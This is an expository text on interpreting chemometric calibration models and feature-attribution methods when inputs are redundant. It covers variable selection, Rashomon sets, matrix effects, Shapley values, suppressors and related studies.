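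A PLS model on the full spectra (389 points after preprocessing) had a typical test error of 3.23 degrees. Covariance selection reduced the spectrum to 15 wavelengths and the genetic algorithm to 23, and both gave a test error of 3.19. Kennard–Stone, which chooses inputs that are as different from one another as possible, selected 15 wavelengths and gave an error of 3.22. The three subsets agreed only partly, and in some peaks only one method selected any wavelengths. Westad and Marini explain that several peaks are overtones of the same vibrations, so one peak can replace another.

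The methods that made the fewest mistakes in the simulation did not predict best. The 115 wavelengths with a high VIP gave a test error of 3.40. The 113 with a high selectivity ratio gave 3.63, the largest of all, although they had the smallest error on the calibration samples. The selectivity-ratio model used 12 latent variables, compared with 8 for the full spectrum, so it may have overfitted. It may also have left out useful suppressors. Westad and Marini do not consider the differences in prediction between methods significant, so these errors are a weak basis for ranking the scores.

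The other data set, named after the drug researcher David Selwood, contains the 31 compounds and 53 descriptors that Kubinyi searched. Because it is small, Westad and Marini did not set aside a test set. They compared the five highest-ranked descriptors from seven methods. ATCH1 was in the top five for all seven. The top fives were similar among methods that score inputs one at a time and varied more among methods that search for combinations. Most of the descriptors whose names begin with ATCH have correlations of 0.54 to 0.60 with the compounds' activity, and the genetic algorithm kept only one of them, probably because the others added little.

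Selecting inputs can also discard the actual cause. Westad and Marini give the example of a model that predicts liver cirrhosis from age, sex and alcohol consumption. Because men drink more than women on average, a stepwise search might keep sex and leave out alcohol. They recommend plotting both the selected and discarded inputs by how strongly each correlates with the model's latent variables. Alcohol would then appear close to sex, and a reader would at least see that it was a possible cause.

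The best combination found for the Selwood data has five descriptors and explains 64% of the variation in cross-validation. One of the five, MOFI-Z, has a correlation of 0.00 with activity. A selectivity ratio would rank it near the bottom, even though a search for the best combination keeps it. MOFI-Z may be a suppressor, or it may have entered the model by chance, and 31 compounds are too few to tell which.

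## Can chemists interpret one calibration model when many predict equally well?

The diesel spectra gave three short lists of wavelengths that overlapped only partly, yet models using them predicted almost equally well. Accuracy therefore can't show which list, if any, reflects the chemistry. Complete regression vectors raise the same problem, and chemists disagree about whether they can still interpret a calibration model. Some conclude that nobody can explain one, while others think its main patterns have a chemical meaning even when its individual weights don't.

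### The Rashomon set

Many different models can fit the same data equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given class whose prediction error is within a chosen margin θ of the best model's.

For linear models, the eigenvalues determine how large the set is. Let b* be the weights with the lowest mean squared error. Changing them to b raises that error by

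(b − b*)′R(b − b*)

where R is the correlation matrix of the standardised inputs. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the weights can therefore move a distance of √(θ/λ) before the extra error exceeds θ.

In the earlier example, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the noise variance is one and the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With θ = 0.01, a margin of 1%, the weights can move only 0.07 in the direction where both rise, but 1.0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The set includes the weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2), as well as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A chemist would need about 1,600 test samples before the difference in error between (1.2, −0.2) and the best model was likely to exceed two standard errors.

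The Rashomon set remains even as the chemist collects more calibration samples. With more data, the chemist could estimate the best weights, 0.5 and 0.5, more precisely, but 1.2 and −0.2 would still predict almost as well. In a spectrum, hundreds of eigenvalues are close to zero, so two regression vectors in the set can look completely different.

### Thirty thousand random models

In *Perspective on Chemometric Data Analysis Processes*, Kalivas and Spiers collect examples of the Rashomon effect from spectroscopy. In one example, they drew 10,000 random subsets of wavelengths at each of three sizes from a near-infrared data set and fitted an ordinary regression to each subset. Many of the models predicted well even though they used different wavelengths. Perhaps a few wavelengths appeared more often than the rest among the better models.

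We expect this under the mixture model, because many small sets of wavelengths contain nearly the same information, although some are more sensitive to noise. With 30,000 models, luck also makes the best ones look better than they are.

The few favoured wavelengths may still be informative. Kalivas and Spiers suggest looking for them with the variable importance cloud, a method by Dong and Rudin that shows how important each input is across all the good models. It can show that a wavelength matters only when another is missing. In the two-input example, the good models lie close to the line b₁ + b₂ = 1, so an analyst would see that each input can replace the other.

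Other routine choices have a similar effect. Kalivas and Spiers show that ridge models with different penalties can have different regression vectors but similar errors. The same happened when they varied the number of PLS latent variables and how thoroughly preprocessing removed unwanted variation from the spectra. They also cite studies in which a new random draw of calibration samples changed the direction and length of the regression vector, but the models still predicted the left-out samples accurately.

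In the 1990s the chemometrician Paul Geladi proposed the regression model comparison plot as a way to compare such models. The chemist fits many models, from very simple to very complex, by PLS, principal component regression and ridge regression. The chemist then puts each model's regression vector in a row of a table, as if it were a sample's spectrum, and uses principal component analysis to reduce each row to a few scores. In a plot of these scores, each point represents a model, and models with similar regression vectors lie close together.

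Geladi expected accurate models to form one cluster, and underfitted and overfitted models to form others. Kalivas and Spiers show these clusters for PLS and ridge models built from many splits of a near-infrared data set and a drug-design data set. Geladi also suggested changing the scores of a good model to generate more models that predict well.

The plots partly support both sides of the dispute, because the accurate models have different shapes but enough in common to stand apart from the others. How close together they appear depends partly on which other models the chemist plots, because overfitted regression vectors tend to be much longer and can dominate the axes.

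### Matrix effects

Kalivas and Spiers attribute the existence of many different models that predict well to matrix effects. In analytical chemistry, the matrix is everything in a sample except the analyte, and a matrix effect is anything that alters the signal the pure analyte would give. They use the term broadly to include interferents, interactions between molecules, sample preparation and measurement conditions. For example, warm and cold grain with the same protein content have slightly different spectra.

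In the notation of the earlier mixture model, and without noise, their description of the spectra is

X = CK + AM

As before, C holds the concentrations and K the spectra of the pure substances. Each row of M is a distortion that a matrix effect can add to a spectrum, and A holds the strength of each distortion in each sample. Different combinations of substances and distortions can produce almost the same spectrum, so a chemist generally can't tell how much each contributed. Two samples with nearly identical spectra can contain very different amounts of analyte.

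From this, Kalivas and Spiers conclude that "chemometric models cannot be explained". Anyone can see how a regression vector turns readings into a prediction by multiplying and adding, but Kalivas and Spiers call this interpretation. An explanation would give the reason the weight at 1700 nanometres has the value it does. That value depends on the matrix effects of the particular calibration samples, and nobody can separate those effects.

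Knowing some of the spectra may not be enough to determine the regression vector. A chemist can require the vector to return 1 for the analyte's spectrum and 0 for the spectrum of each known interferent. In Olivieri's two-wavelength example, these two conditions determine both weights. With 701 wavelengths and five known substances, there are only five conditions for 701 weights, so infinitely many regression vectors satisfy them.

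Still, the conclusion is too broad as a general rule. A chemist who knows both spectra in the two-wavelength example can say exactly why the first weight is negative. Kalivas and Spiers limit their claim to normal conditions and present knowledge, and accept that matrix effects hardly vary in some chemical systems. Their examples do show that accurate prediction can't justify a chemical interpretation of one regression vector, because other vectors that predict equally well would support different interpretations.

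They recommend predicting with many dissimilar models and trusting a prediction more when the models agree. The two-input example shows why this can work. For readings of 1 and 1, the weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) both predict 1. For readings of 1 and −1, a combination that hardly ever occurs in calibration, they predict 1.4 and −1.4, so the chemist can see that the prediction is doubtful. But if all the models relied on the same misleading correlation, such as the one between a fatty acid and total fat, they could agree and still be wrong.

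### The case for shared patterns

Chemists who think in terms of latent variables can accept all these examples and still interpret their models. In the two-input example, the individual weights differ across the Rashomon set, but their sum is always between 0.9 and 1.1. An analyst can therefore say what happens to the prediction when both inputs rise together.

On this view, it was a mistake to expect an answer about single wavelengths. Burnham, MacGregor and Viveros apply the same point to error bars in *Interpretation of regression coefficients under a latent variable regression model*. They note that chemists had begun to calculate confidence intervals for PLS weights, but that it is unclear what these intervals refer to until the analyst has defined the weights.

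Kalivas and Spiers object that the choice of latent variables is also arbitrary. A chemist can build the same regression vector from principal components or from PLS latent variables, and would interpret it differently in each case. This is a good argument against giving each latent variable its own chemical meaning, but it doesn't apply to the pattern of the whole model. That pattern shows how each wavelength varies with the model's output, and it is the same whichever latent variables the chemist used. As we saw earlier, even the weights (1.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1.2) have nearly identical patterns.

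With a latent-variable model, the chemist can also keep track of removed wavelengths on the plots that Westad and Marini recommend in *Variable Selection and Redundancy in Multivariate Regression Models*. Each input's coordinates are its correlations with the first two latent variables, and the square of each correlation is the share of the input's variance that the latent variable explains. If a removed wavelength lies beside a selected one and the two latent variables explain most of the variance of both, the wavelengths carry nearly the same information. According to Westad and Marini, the interpretation is then the same whichever of the two the procedure kept. The graphs by Kvalheim and colleagues also show how much of each input's variation is related to the target and how much is systematic but unrelated to it.

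These displays help chemists avoid reading too much into a short list of wavelengths. They can't identify a cause among neighboring inputs or reveal one that nobody measured.

The strongest evidence that a regression vector can have chemical meaning comes from a study of a device that estimates glucose from Raman spectra of the skin at the base of the thumb. In *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People*, Pors, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) fitted a separate PLS model for each of 160 people with diabetes, using 26 days of measurements, and tested each model over another 15 days. The typical error was 1.9 millimoles per litre, and it grew by less than 10% during the test period.

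The thickness of the skin's dead outer layer and the strength of its fluorescence vary from person to person, so the matrix effects did too. The 160 regression vectors nevertheless had similar shapes. The largest positive and negative weights in their average coincided with the main peaks in the spectrum of a glucose solution. Pors and colleagues conclude that the correlation between spectra and glucose is not spurious.

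This result is hard to reconcile with the view that matrix effects make every regression vector unexplainable. Some of the agreement may come from the method, because PLS with the same preprocessing tends to choose similar members of each person's Rashomon set. But that wouldn't align the weights with the peaks of glucose, whose spectrum played no part in fitting the models. The match explains only part of each vector, as other weights have to correct for the skin, and the models needed about 21 latent variables on average. (Several of the researchers work for RSP Systems, the company behind the device.)

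### Sugar in plums

Without a reference spectrum, chemists sometimes treat consistency as evidence, because wavelengths that a search selects every time seem less likely to be accidental. In *Robust Wavelength Selection for Partial Least Squares Sugar Content Estimation*, Kanebako, Koshikawa and colleagues (2026) designed a search to be more consistent than a genetic algorithm and tested it on 40 near-infrared spectra of plums.

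They divided the 600 points of each spectrum into 60 regions and averaged the readings within each. This leaves 2⁶⁰ possible subsets of regions, about a billion billion. They scored each subset they tried by the cross-validated error of PLS on its regions, using the number of latent variables, up to 35, that gave the lowest error.

The search, known as combinatorial Bayesian optimisation, starts by scoring some random subsets. It then fits a simple formula that predicts a subset's score from the regions it contains, with one term for each region and one for each of the 1,770 pairs. A statistical prior pushes most of these terms towards zero. Many versions of the formula are compatible with the scores so far, so the computer draws one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and finds the subset with the best predicted score. It scores that subset with PLS, adds the result to the data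 and fits the formula again. Kanebako and colleagues ran 500 rounds. They tried both an ordinary computer and a quantum one for finding the subset with the best predicted score, and the choice made no clear difference.

Without selection, the error was about 0.4 degrees Brix (a measure of sugar content) in plums that measured about 20 degrees. The search reduced the error to below about 0.2. A simpler search that changed one region at a time reached the same error within 200 rounds, so the first search's main advantage was consistency.

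| Measure | Bayesian optimisation | Genetic algorithm | Simulated annealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regions, out of 60, on which two runs disagree | 19.2 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Rise in error after removing one selected region | 0.044 | 0.147 | 0.219 |

Simulated annealing is a random search that accepts fewer changes for the worse as it goes on. Two subsets chosen by tossing a coin for each region would differ on about 30 regions, so the simulated annealing runs had little in common. The new method was much more consistent, but its runs still differed on about a third of the regions.

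The error of 0.2 is probably too low, because cross-validation on the same 40 plums guided the search. Kanebako and colleagues also chose the number of regions by how well the resulting model predicted. They acknowledge that an independent test set might reveal selection bias.

The repeated runs also use those 40 plums, so they show how much the result depends on the random steps of the search, but not how much it would change with other plums. If a region correlates with sugar by chance in this sample, a better search will find it more reliably.

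Kanebako and colleagues count it as a strength that removing a selected region usually raised the error only slightly. A small rise can also mean that other selected regions contain the same information. This redundancy is good for a model, but it makes it harder to tell which region matters.

The new method most consistently favoured the range from 1500 to 1980 nanometres. Sugar and water both absorb there, and plum juice with more sugar has less water in the same volume. Kanebako and colleagues leave a comparison with sugar's known absorption bands to future work.

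### Reproducible and wrong

A biased procedure can make the same wrong choice in every new set of samples, so agreement across them doesn't show that the choice is right. Suppose one reading responds to a particular fatty acid but is noisy, so it has a correlation of 0.82 with the amount of acid. Another reading responds only to the other fats in the milk, whose amount has a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of acid. A chemist who keeps the reading with the higher correlation will choose the second one in more than 99% of data sets of 100 samples each. Larger data sets make this wrong choice even more likely.

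The second reading is the better predictor in milk of this kind, so the procedure works for prediction, but it does not identify where the acid absorbs. To find that out, the chemist needs evidence from outside the calibration data.

### Changing what is in the sample

One way to get such evidence is to leave out the analyte. By the late 1990s, published studies claimed to have measured blood glucose by shining near-infrared light through the skin. Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998) tested these claims in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra*. They recorded spectra of samples that imitated human tissue but contained no glucose, assigned invented glucose values to them and fitted PLS models.

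The models couldn't predict the invented values when they were in random order, but appeared to predict them when they followed a pattern over time, with essentially the same errors as in the published studies. Some uncontrolled condition of the experiment had changed over time and happened to correlate with the invented values. Arnold and colleagues showed that errors of that size were not evidence that a model had detected glucose, though they did not prove that the earlier studies had failed to detect it.

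A chemist can also divide a natural sample into portions, add a different known amount of the pure analyte to each, and scan them in random order. The rest of the sample is nearly the same in every portion, so a reading that changes with the amount added is responding to the analyte or to a side effect of adding it, such as the displacement of water. The chemist can measure how much of the change is due to displacement by adding the same volume of a non-absorbing substance to another portion.

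The same experiment tests the model. If a milk model measures total fat and multiplies it by 0.3, adding 1 gram of the fatty acid raises the prediction by only 0.3 grams instead of 1. Adding 1 gram of a different acid with nearly the same spectrum also raises the prediction by 0.3 grams, although it shouldn't change. Either result would reveal an error that doesn't show up in ordinary test samples.

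Designed mixtures go further by breaking the correlations among all the substances. If a chemist prepares every combination of five substances at a low and a high level, the amount of each substance is uncorrelated with the amounts of the other four across the 32 mixtures. A solvent or filler has to make up the rest of each mixture, so its amount can't vary independently. A wavelength that correlates with the analyte across these mixtures almost certainly responds to it, but many neighbouring wavelengths will correlate with it too, and a good model may use any of them.

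Matrix effects limit what the chemist can conclude about natural samples from such mixtures. A wheat model that fails on mixtures of pure powders may have relied on the natural correlation between protein and moisture, or it may have failed because the powders scatter light differently from ground grain. Adding protein to real grain keeps most of the natural matrix, but the added protein is not embedded in the kernel as the wheat's own protein is.

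## What do attribution methods credit when inputs are redundant?

Unlike a linear calibration model, which has one weight for each wavelength, a neural network has no single weight for each input. Analysts instead score each input by changing it or by calculating how steeply the output would respond to a change. Every such method needs a rule for whether and how the other inputs change at the same time, and when inputs are redundant, that rule largely determines the scores.

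Two identical inputs are enough to show this. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both have mean zero and variance one, and the target is their common value x plus noise. Consider the models

x₁,  (x₁ + x₂)/2  and  10x₁ − 9x₂

All three predict x in every case that can occur, so no test on real data can distinguish them. They belong to the family x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), where c can be any number because x₁ − x₂ is always zero.

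### Permutation importance and integrated gradients

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's error rises when one input stops carrying information. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the cases, leaves the other inputs alone and runs the model again. In a linear model whose errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, the mean squared error rises by

2 × weight² × variance of the input

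The factor of 2 appears because the shuffled and true values are independent draws, so their difference has twice the variance of either.

The two inputs therefore score 2 and 0 in the model x₁, and 0.5 each in the average. In 10x₁ − 9x₂ they score 200 and 162, although always guessing the mean would raise the error by only 1. The scores are this high because the model subtracts two large numbers that normally almost cancel, and shuffling either input prevents that.

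An analyst can avoid such combinations by redrawing the input from its distribution given the other inputs. When two inputs are exact copies, only one value is possible, so redrawing changes nothing and both inputs score zero in all three models. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, for squared error and an ideal model, half this conditional score equals the rise in error when the analyst leaves the input out and refits. A score of zero correctly indicates that the model could do without either input alone, but an analyst who deleted both because both scored zero would lose the whole prediction.

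Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that uses slopes instead of shuffling. The analyst chooses a baseline, such as a black image or the average spectrum, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case in question. At each step, the analyst calculates how fast the output would change if input j alone changed. The score is

(xⱼ − baselineⱼ) × average slope for input j along the line

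The scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its output for the baseline. In a linear model the slope is the weight, so with a baseline of zero the three models give scores of (x, 0), (x/2, x/2) and (10x, −9x).

Every point on this line is a possible input, because the two copies are equal everywhere on it. But the slope for x₁ alone describes the effect of a step away from the line, to a point where x₁ and x₂ differ. The training data contain no such points, so they can't determine how the credit divides between the copies.

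Redundancy also causes trouble when copies share credit equally. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) proves that integrated gradients gives equal scores to inputs that can each replace the whole group. If someone duplicates the top-scoring input often enough, its copies fill the top ranks and push other informative inputs off the list. The paper's method therefore selects the highest-scoring inputs, fixes them at their actual values and recalculates the scores of the rest. When it selects one input at a time, copies of a selected input add no further information, so the method produces a short list without duplicates. However, the choice between copies is arbitrary, and the method doesn't suit an analyst who wants to find every relevant input.

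### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

To calculate Shapley values, imagine that the players in a game enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the group's payoff rises on entry. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of entry. When the rule is applied to a model, the players are the inputs, and a group's payoff v is the output we expect when we know only the inputs in that group. With two inputs there are two orders, so

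φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

The rule doesn't specify what values to use for the absent inputs. The marginal version draws them independently of the inputs that are present, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given those inputs.

For the model 10x₁ − 9x₂ with x₁ = x₂ = x, the expected output is 0 when both inputs are absent and x when both are present. In the marginal version, knowing only x₁ gives 10x, because the independent draws of x₂ average to zero, and knowing only x₂ gives −9x. The first input's value is then ½(10x − 0) + ½(x + 9x) = 10x, and the second's is −9x. In the conditional version, knowing either input means knowing both, so the expected output is already x. Whichever input enters first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input x/2.

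| Model | Permutation importance | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 and 0 | x and 0 | x/2 and x/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | x/2 and x/2 | x/2 and x/2 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 200 and 162 | 10x and −9x | x/2 and x/2 |

Marginal Shapley values describe the model's formula. In any linear model, they equal the weight times the input's distance from its mean, so they match integrated gradients with the average case as the baseline and have all the problems of the weights. Conditional Shapley values describe the data, since they depend only on what the model predicts for inputs that occur. They are therefore the same for all three models and can't show which one the analyst has.

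Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all purposes because conditional values mix association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for managing risk, because computing marginal values involves testing the model on inputs that never occur, and the results can be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated. The two are equal when the inputs are independent.

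### What each version costs

To calculate a marginal value for x = 1, the analyst must run the model on inputs such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The model 10x₁ − 9x₂ then outputs 19, although its predictions on real data rarely exceed 2 or 3. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem for two correlated inputs, where some of the points averaged lie well outside the training data. A neural network's behaviour at such points may be an arbitrary result of training.

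This is a serious weakness in an audit. Suppose a bank must not use the attribute x₁, and x₂ is a near-perfect substitute for it. If the bank switches from x₁ to x₂ (c = −1 in the family above), the marginal score of x₁ falls to zero, but nearly every decision stays the same.

Conditional values would reveal the substitution, but they also credit inputs that the model doesn't use, as happened with body mass index in the model of five-year mortality. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and the model returns x₁. If the inputs agree 90% of the time and both are 1, the conditional values are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, even though changing x₂ would not change the decision.

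Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because the analyst usually doesn't know the conditional distribution and has to approximate it, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. If the inputs are jointly normal, there is a formula, but it requires inverting the covariance matrix of the inputs that are present, the same kind of inverse that makes least-squares weights unstable. With 100 spectra, this inverse doesn't exist for any group of 100 or more wavelengths, so the analyst needs a penalty or some other assumption. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimates of conditional values converged more slowly as the correlation rose.

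One compromise is to calculate marginal values but use only combinations of inputs that resemble real data. With exact copies, all such combinations have x₂ = x₁, so each input again gets x/2.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks with different purposes. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan data to predict default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in such a model an input's marginal value is the change in the log odds of default when that input is set to its average. Applicants could use this ranking to lower their predicted risk, but doing so would not necessarily make them more likely to repay.

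For the second task, they took real activity measurements for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values give some credit to genes the lasso dropped. This also produces more false leads, which a biologist choosing genes for further experiments may accept. Conditional values don't show which gene in a correlated group affects the response.

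### Credit for the suppressor

Conditional values can credit an input that has no association with the target, as the suppressor example from chemical calibration shows. The reading x₁ is the analyte plus the interferent, x₂ is the interferent alone, and the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the analyte exactly. The analyte and the interferent are independent standard normal variables.

The marginal values are x₁ and −x₂. For the conditional values, we need the expected output given each reading alone. If we know only x₁, we expect half of it to be interferent, so the expected output is x₁/2. If we know only x₂, the expected output is 0, because x₂ says nothing about the analyte. The suppressor's conditional value is therefore

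φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½[(x₁ − x₂) − x₁/2] = x₁/4 − x₂/2

and the first reading gets the remainder, 3x₁/4 − x₂/2.

Suppose a sample has 2 more units of analyte than average and an average amount of interferent. The readings, also relative to the average, are 2 and 0. The marginal values are 2 and 0, but the conditional values are 1.5 and 0.5. The suppressor, x₂, gets a quarter of the credit for a reading of zero because we can infer from that reading that the other detector's 2 is all analyte. The conditional values sensibly describe what we learn from x₂, but a reader could easily take them to mean that x₂ detects the analyte.

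Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that many popular methods give a suppressor in a similar two-class problem. The table applies the definitions to x₁ − x₂.

| Method | How it scores an input | x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Distance from baseline times average slope | x₁ | −x₂ |
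| Partial dependence | Average output at a given value, with the other input drawn independently | x₁ | −x₂ |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted to outputs near the case | about 1 | about −1 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change in the inputs that lowers the output by 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Average gain in expected output | 3x₁/4 − x₂/2 | x₁/4 − x₂/2 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases that have a given value | x₁/2 | 0 |
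| Pattern | Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The M-plot and the pattern relate each input to the output on its own, whereas a conditional Shapley value also measures what an input adds once another is known. This difference matters more than whether a method accounts for correlations in the data, which is how Wilming and colleagues explain the zeros. Conditional Shapley values account for those correlations too.

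Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that some inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the target is whether the results differ. Neither toss alone gives any information about the target, so each would score zero if scored on its own, even though together they determine it. A method that gives every suppressor a score of zero by looking at inputs separately will also miss such pairs.

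The confusion also affects decisions about whether a model is safe to use. If a watermark in an image classifier's inputs gets a high attribution score, an auditor may conclude that the classifier has learned a shortcut and will fail on images without the mark. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that the watermark could instead be a suppressor, and that attribution scores can't distinguish the two. The calibration model, x₁ − x₂, still returns the analyte if the interferent disappears from future samples, whereas a model that relied on a shortcut would fail without it. Testing the classifier on images without watermarks would distinguish the two cases.

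### A standard of correctness

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues trace these problems to how attribution methods are developed. Researchers usually start with an algorithm and call its output an explanation, without first stating what a correct explanation would be. One of the paper's examples is LIME, whose inventors did not define which inputs it should highlight. The algorithm itself therefore serves as the definition of importance, so no result can count as an error.

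Some methods satisfy formal axioms, such as one that requires a score of zero for any input the model's formula doesn't depend on. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks, but point out that the axioms don't connect the scores to any use. The three models with identical inputs support this, because marginal values satisfy the zero-score axiom for all three, yet the value for x₁ ranges from x/2 to 10x.

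Haufe and colleagues also reject methods that use only the model. The weights 1 and −1 remove an interferent when the inputs share one, but combine two separate pieces of evidence when the inputs are independent, so the formula alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state the question first, derive a criterion for a correct answer, and then test methods on artificial data for which the answer is known. Chemists follow much the same procedure when they add noise variables or simulate spectra.

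Their own criterion, the statistical association property, requires any input with a nonzero score to be associated with the target. This condition is necessary but weak, since a method that gave every input a score of zero would satisfy it. It also allows any division of credit between two copies of an input, because both are associated with the target. There is a stronger case for stating a criterion than for using this one, which would not suit the engineer looking for a faulty detector.

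### Fewer false positives in non-linear models

For linear models, converting weights into a pattern removes suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, which applies this conversion to one case at a time. It first fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the case, as LIME does. It then regresses each input on the linear model's output over the training data, giving more weight to examples close to the case.

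The paper illustrates the method with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁s₂ exactly. Its slopes with respect to the three inputs are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so the suppressor x₃ usually gets a nonzero score from methods based on slopes. Its covariance with the local linear model's output is

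Var(d) × [s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂)] = 0

and PatternLocal therefore gives it a score of zero.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples spread about equally in all directions, so the correlations between inputs fade. The pattern then becomes proportional to the slopes again, and the suppressor receives credit again. The neighbourhood must be small enough for a linear model to fit but large enough to preserve the correlations.

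Tests of PatternLocal used 64-by-64-pixel images in which small block shapes determined the class and smooth background noise acted as a suppressor. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of shapes. When the shapes could also move and rotate, it still outperformed those methods but did no better than simple edge detectors.

A harder test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two measures of error. Misplacement is how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. The other measure is the share of the total score outside the lesions. The last two columns include only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

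| Method | Misplacement, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Misplacement, high scores | Share outside, high scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |

PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and was worse than integrated gradients when all scores were included, but it had the lowest misplacement of the nine methods tested when only high scores were included. Integrated gradients did better than PatternLocal on average in both comparisons on the share outside the lesions, which measures false positives more directly, although its results for high scores varied widely between images (a standard deviation of 43 percentage points). Part of PatternLocal's error comes from scoring whole segments of the image, which don't follow the lesions' edges.

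The researchers also tuned each method's settings on validation images by comparing its scores with the correct answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several others had none. An analyst with real scans doesn't know the correct answer, so they can't choose the neighbourhood this way. The evidence that PatternLocal reduces false positives is therefore good for designed images with known suppressors but weak for realistic ones.

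### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues start from the opposite complaint, that redundant inputs get too little credit. They regard a conditional score of zero as right for deciding which inputs to keep, but misleading for describing which inputs carry a signal. Their method, disentangled feature importance, has three steps:

1. Transform the inputs into the same number of independent latent variables.
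2. Score each latent variable by how much of the variation in the prediction depends on it.
3. Pass these scores back to the original inputs according to how strongly each input responds to each latent variable.

In one simulation, the target is 5x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own. The predictable variance is 25. Leaving out x₁ and refitting would raise the mean squared error by only 9, because x₂ can replace much of x₁. For normally distributed inputs, the formulas for disentangled importance assign 17 to x₁ and 8 to x₂.

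Shapley importance, an older method, gives the same answer. It divides explained variance among the inputs instead of the model's output, and *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how it distributes shared information among redundant inputs. Here x₁ alone explains 25, x₂ alone explains 16, and together they explain 25, so the Shapley shares are ½(25) + ½(25 − 16) = 17 for x₁ and ½(16) + ½(25 − 25) = 8 for x₂. The two methods always agree for a linear model with two standardised normal inputs. In this case, the new method's practical advantages are that it doesn't need a new model for every subset of inputs and that it comes with confidence intervals.

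It also credits suppressors. In the model x₁ − x₂, the suppressor x₂ gets 25% of the explained variance, again the same as its Shapley share. Du and colleagues guarantee a score of zero only for irrelevant inputs that are independent of all the others. This doesn't cover suppressors, which work because they are correlated with other inputs.

The scores also depend on the transformation in the first step. For two exact copies, Du and colleagues use the shared value as one latent variable and unrelated noise as the other. Each copy then gets the full explained variance, so the scores add up to twice that variance. With the transformation they use for normally distributed inputs, two inputs with a correlation just below 1 each get about half of the explained variance. They acknowledge this dependence and advise analysts to report the transformation. They also say that the scores are not causal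 and that the transformation is difficult to estimate when there are many inputs and few samples, as is usual in spectroscopy.

### Learning the causal graph from the same data

None of these methods separates causes from correlates. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to do so in *Causal SHAP* by adding a causal graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, to SHAP, a widely used family of methods for approximating Shapley values. One algorithm learns the graph from the data. It links every pair of variables, removes the link between any two that are independent given some of the others, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Causal SHAP multiplies each input's Shapley value by that input's share of the total causal effect on the target, then rescales the values so that they add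 up to the prediction.

In a simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. The algorithm recovered the correct graph, and coffee got a score of zero, compared with 1.95 from a standard SHAP method. The method therefore works when the graph is right. The zero may still be wrong as a description of the model, because a model trained on all three inputs can use coffee, and changing coffee consumption would then change its output.

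Collinearity makes the graph much less likely to be right. Suppose the target is x₁ plus noise with variance one, x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁, and there are 100 samples. After controlling for x₂, the correlation between x₁ and the target is only 0.14. A test at the 5% significance level would miss this correlation in about 70% of data sets, and the algorithm would then delete the link from x₁, the true cause, to the target.

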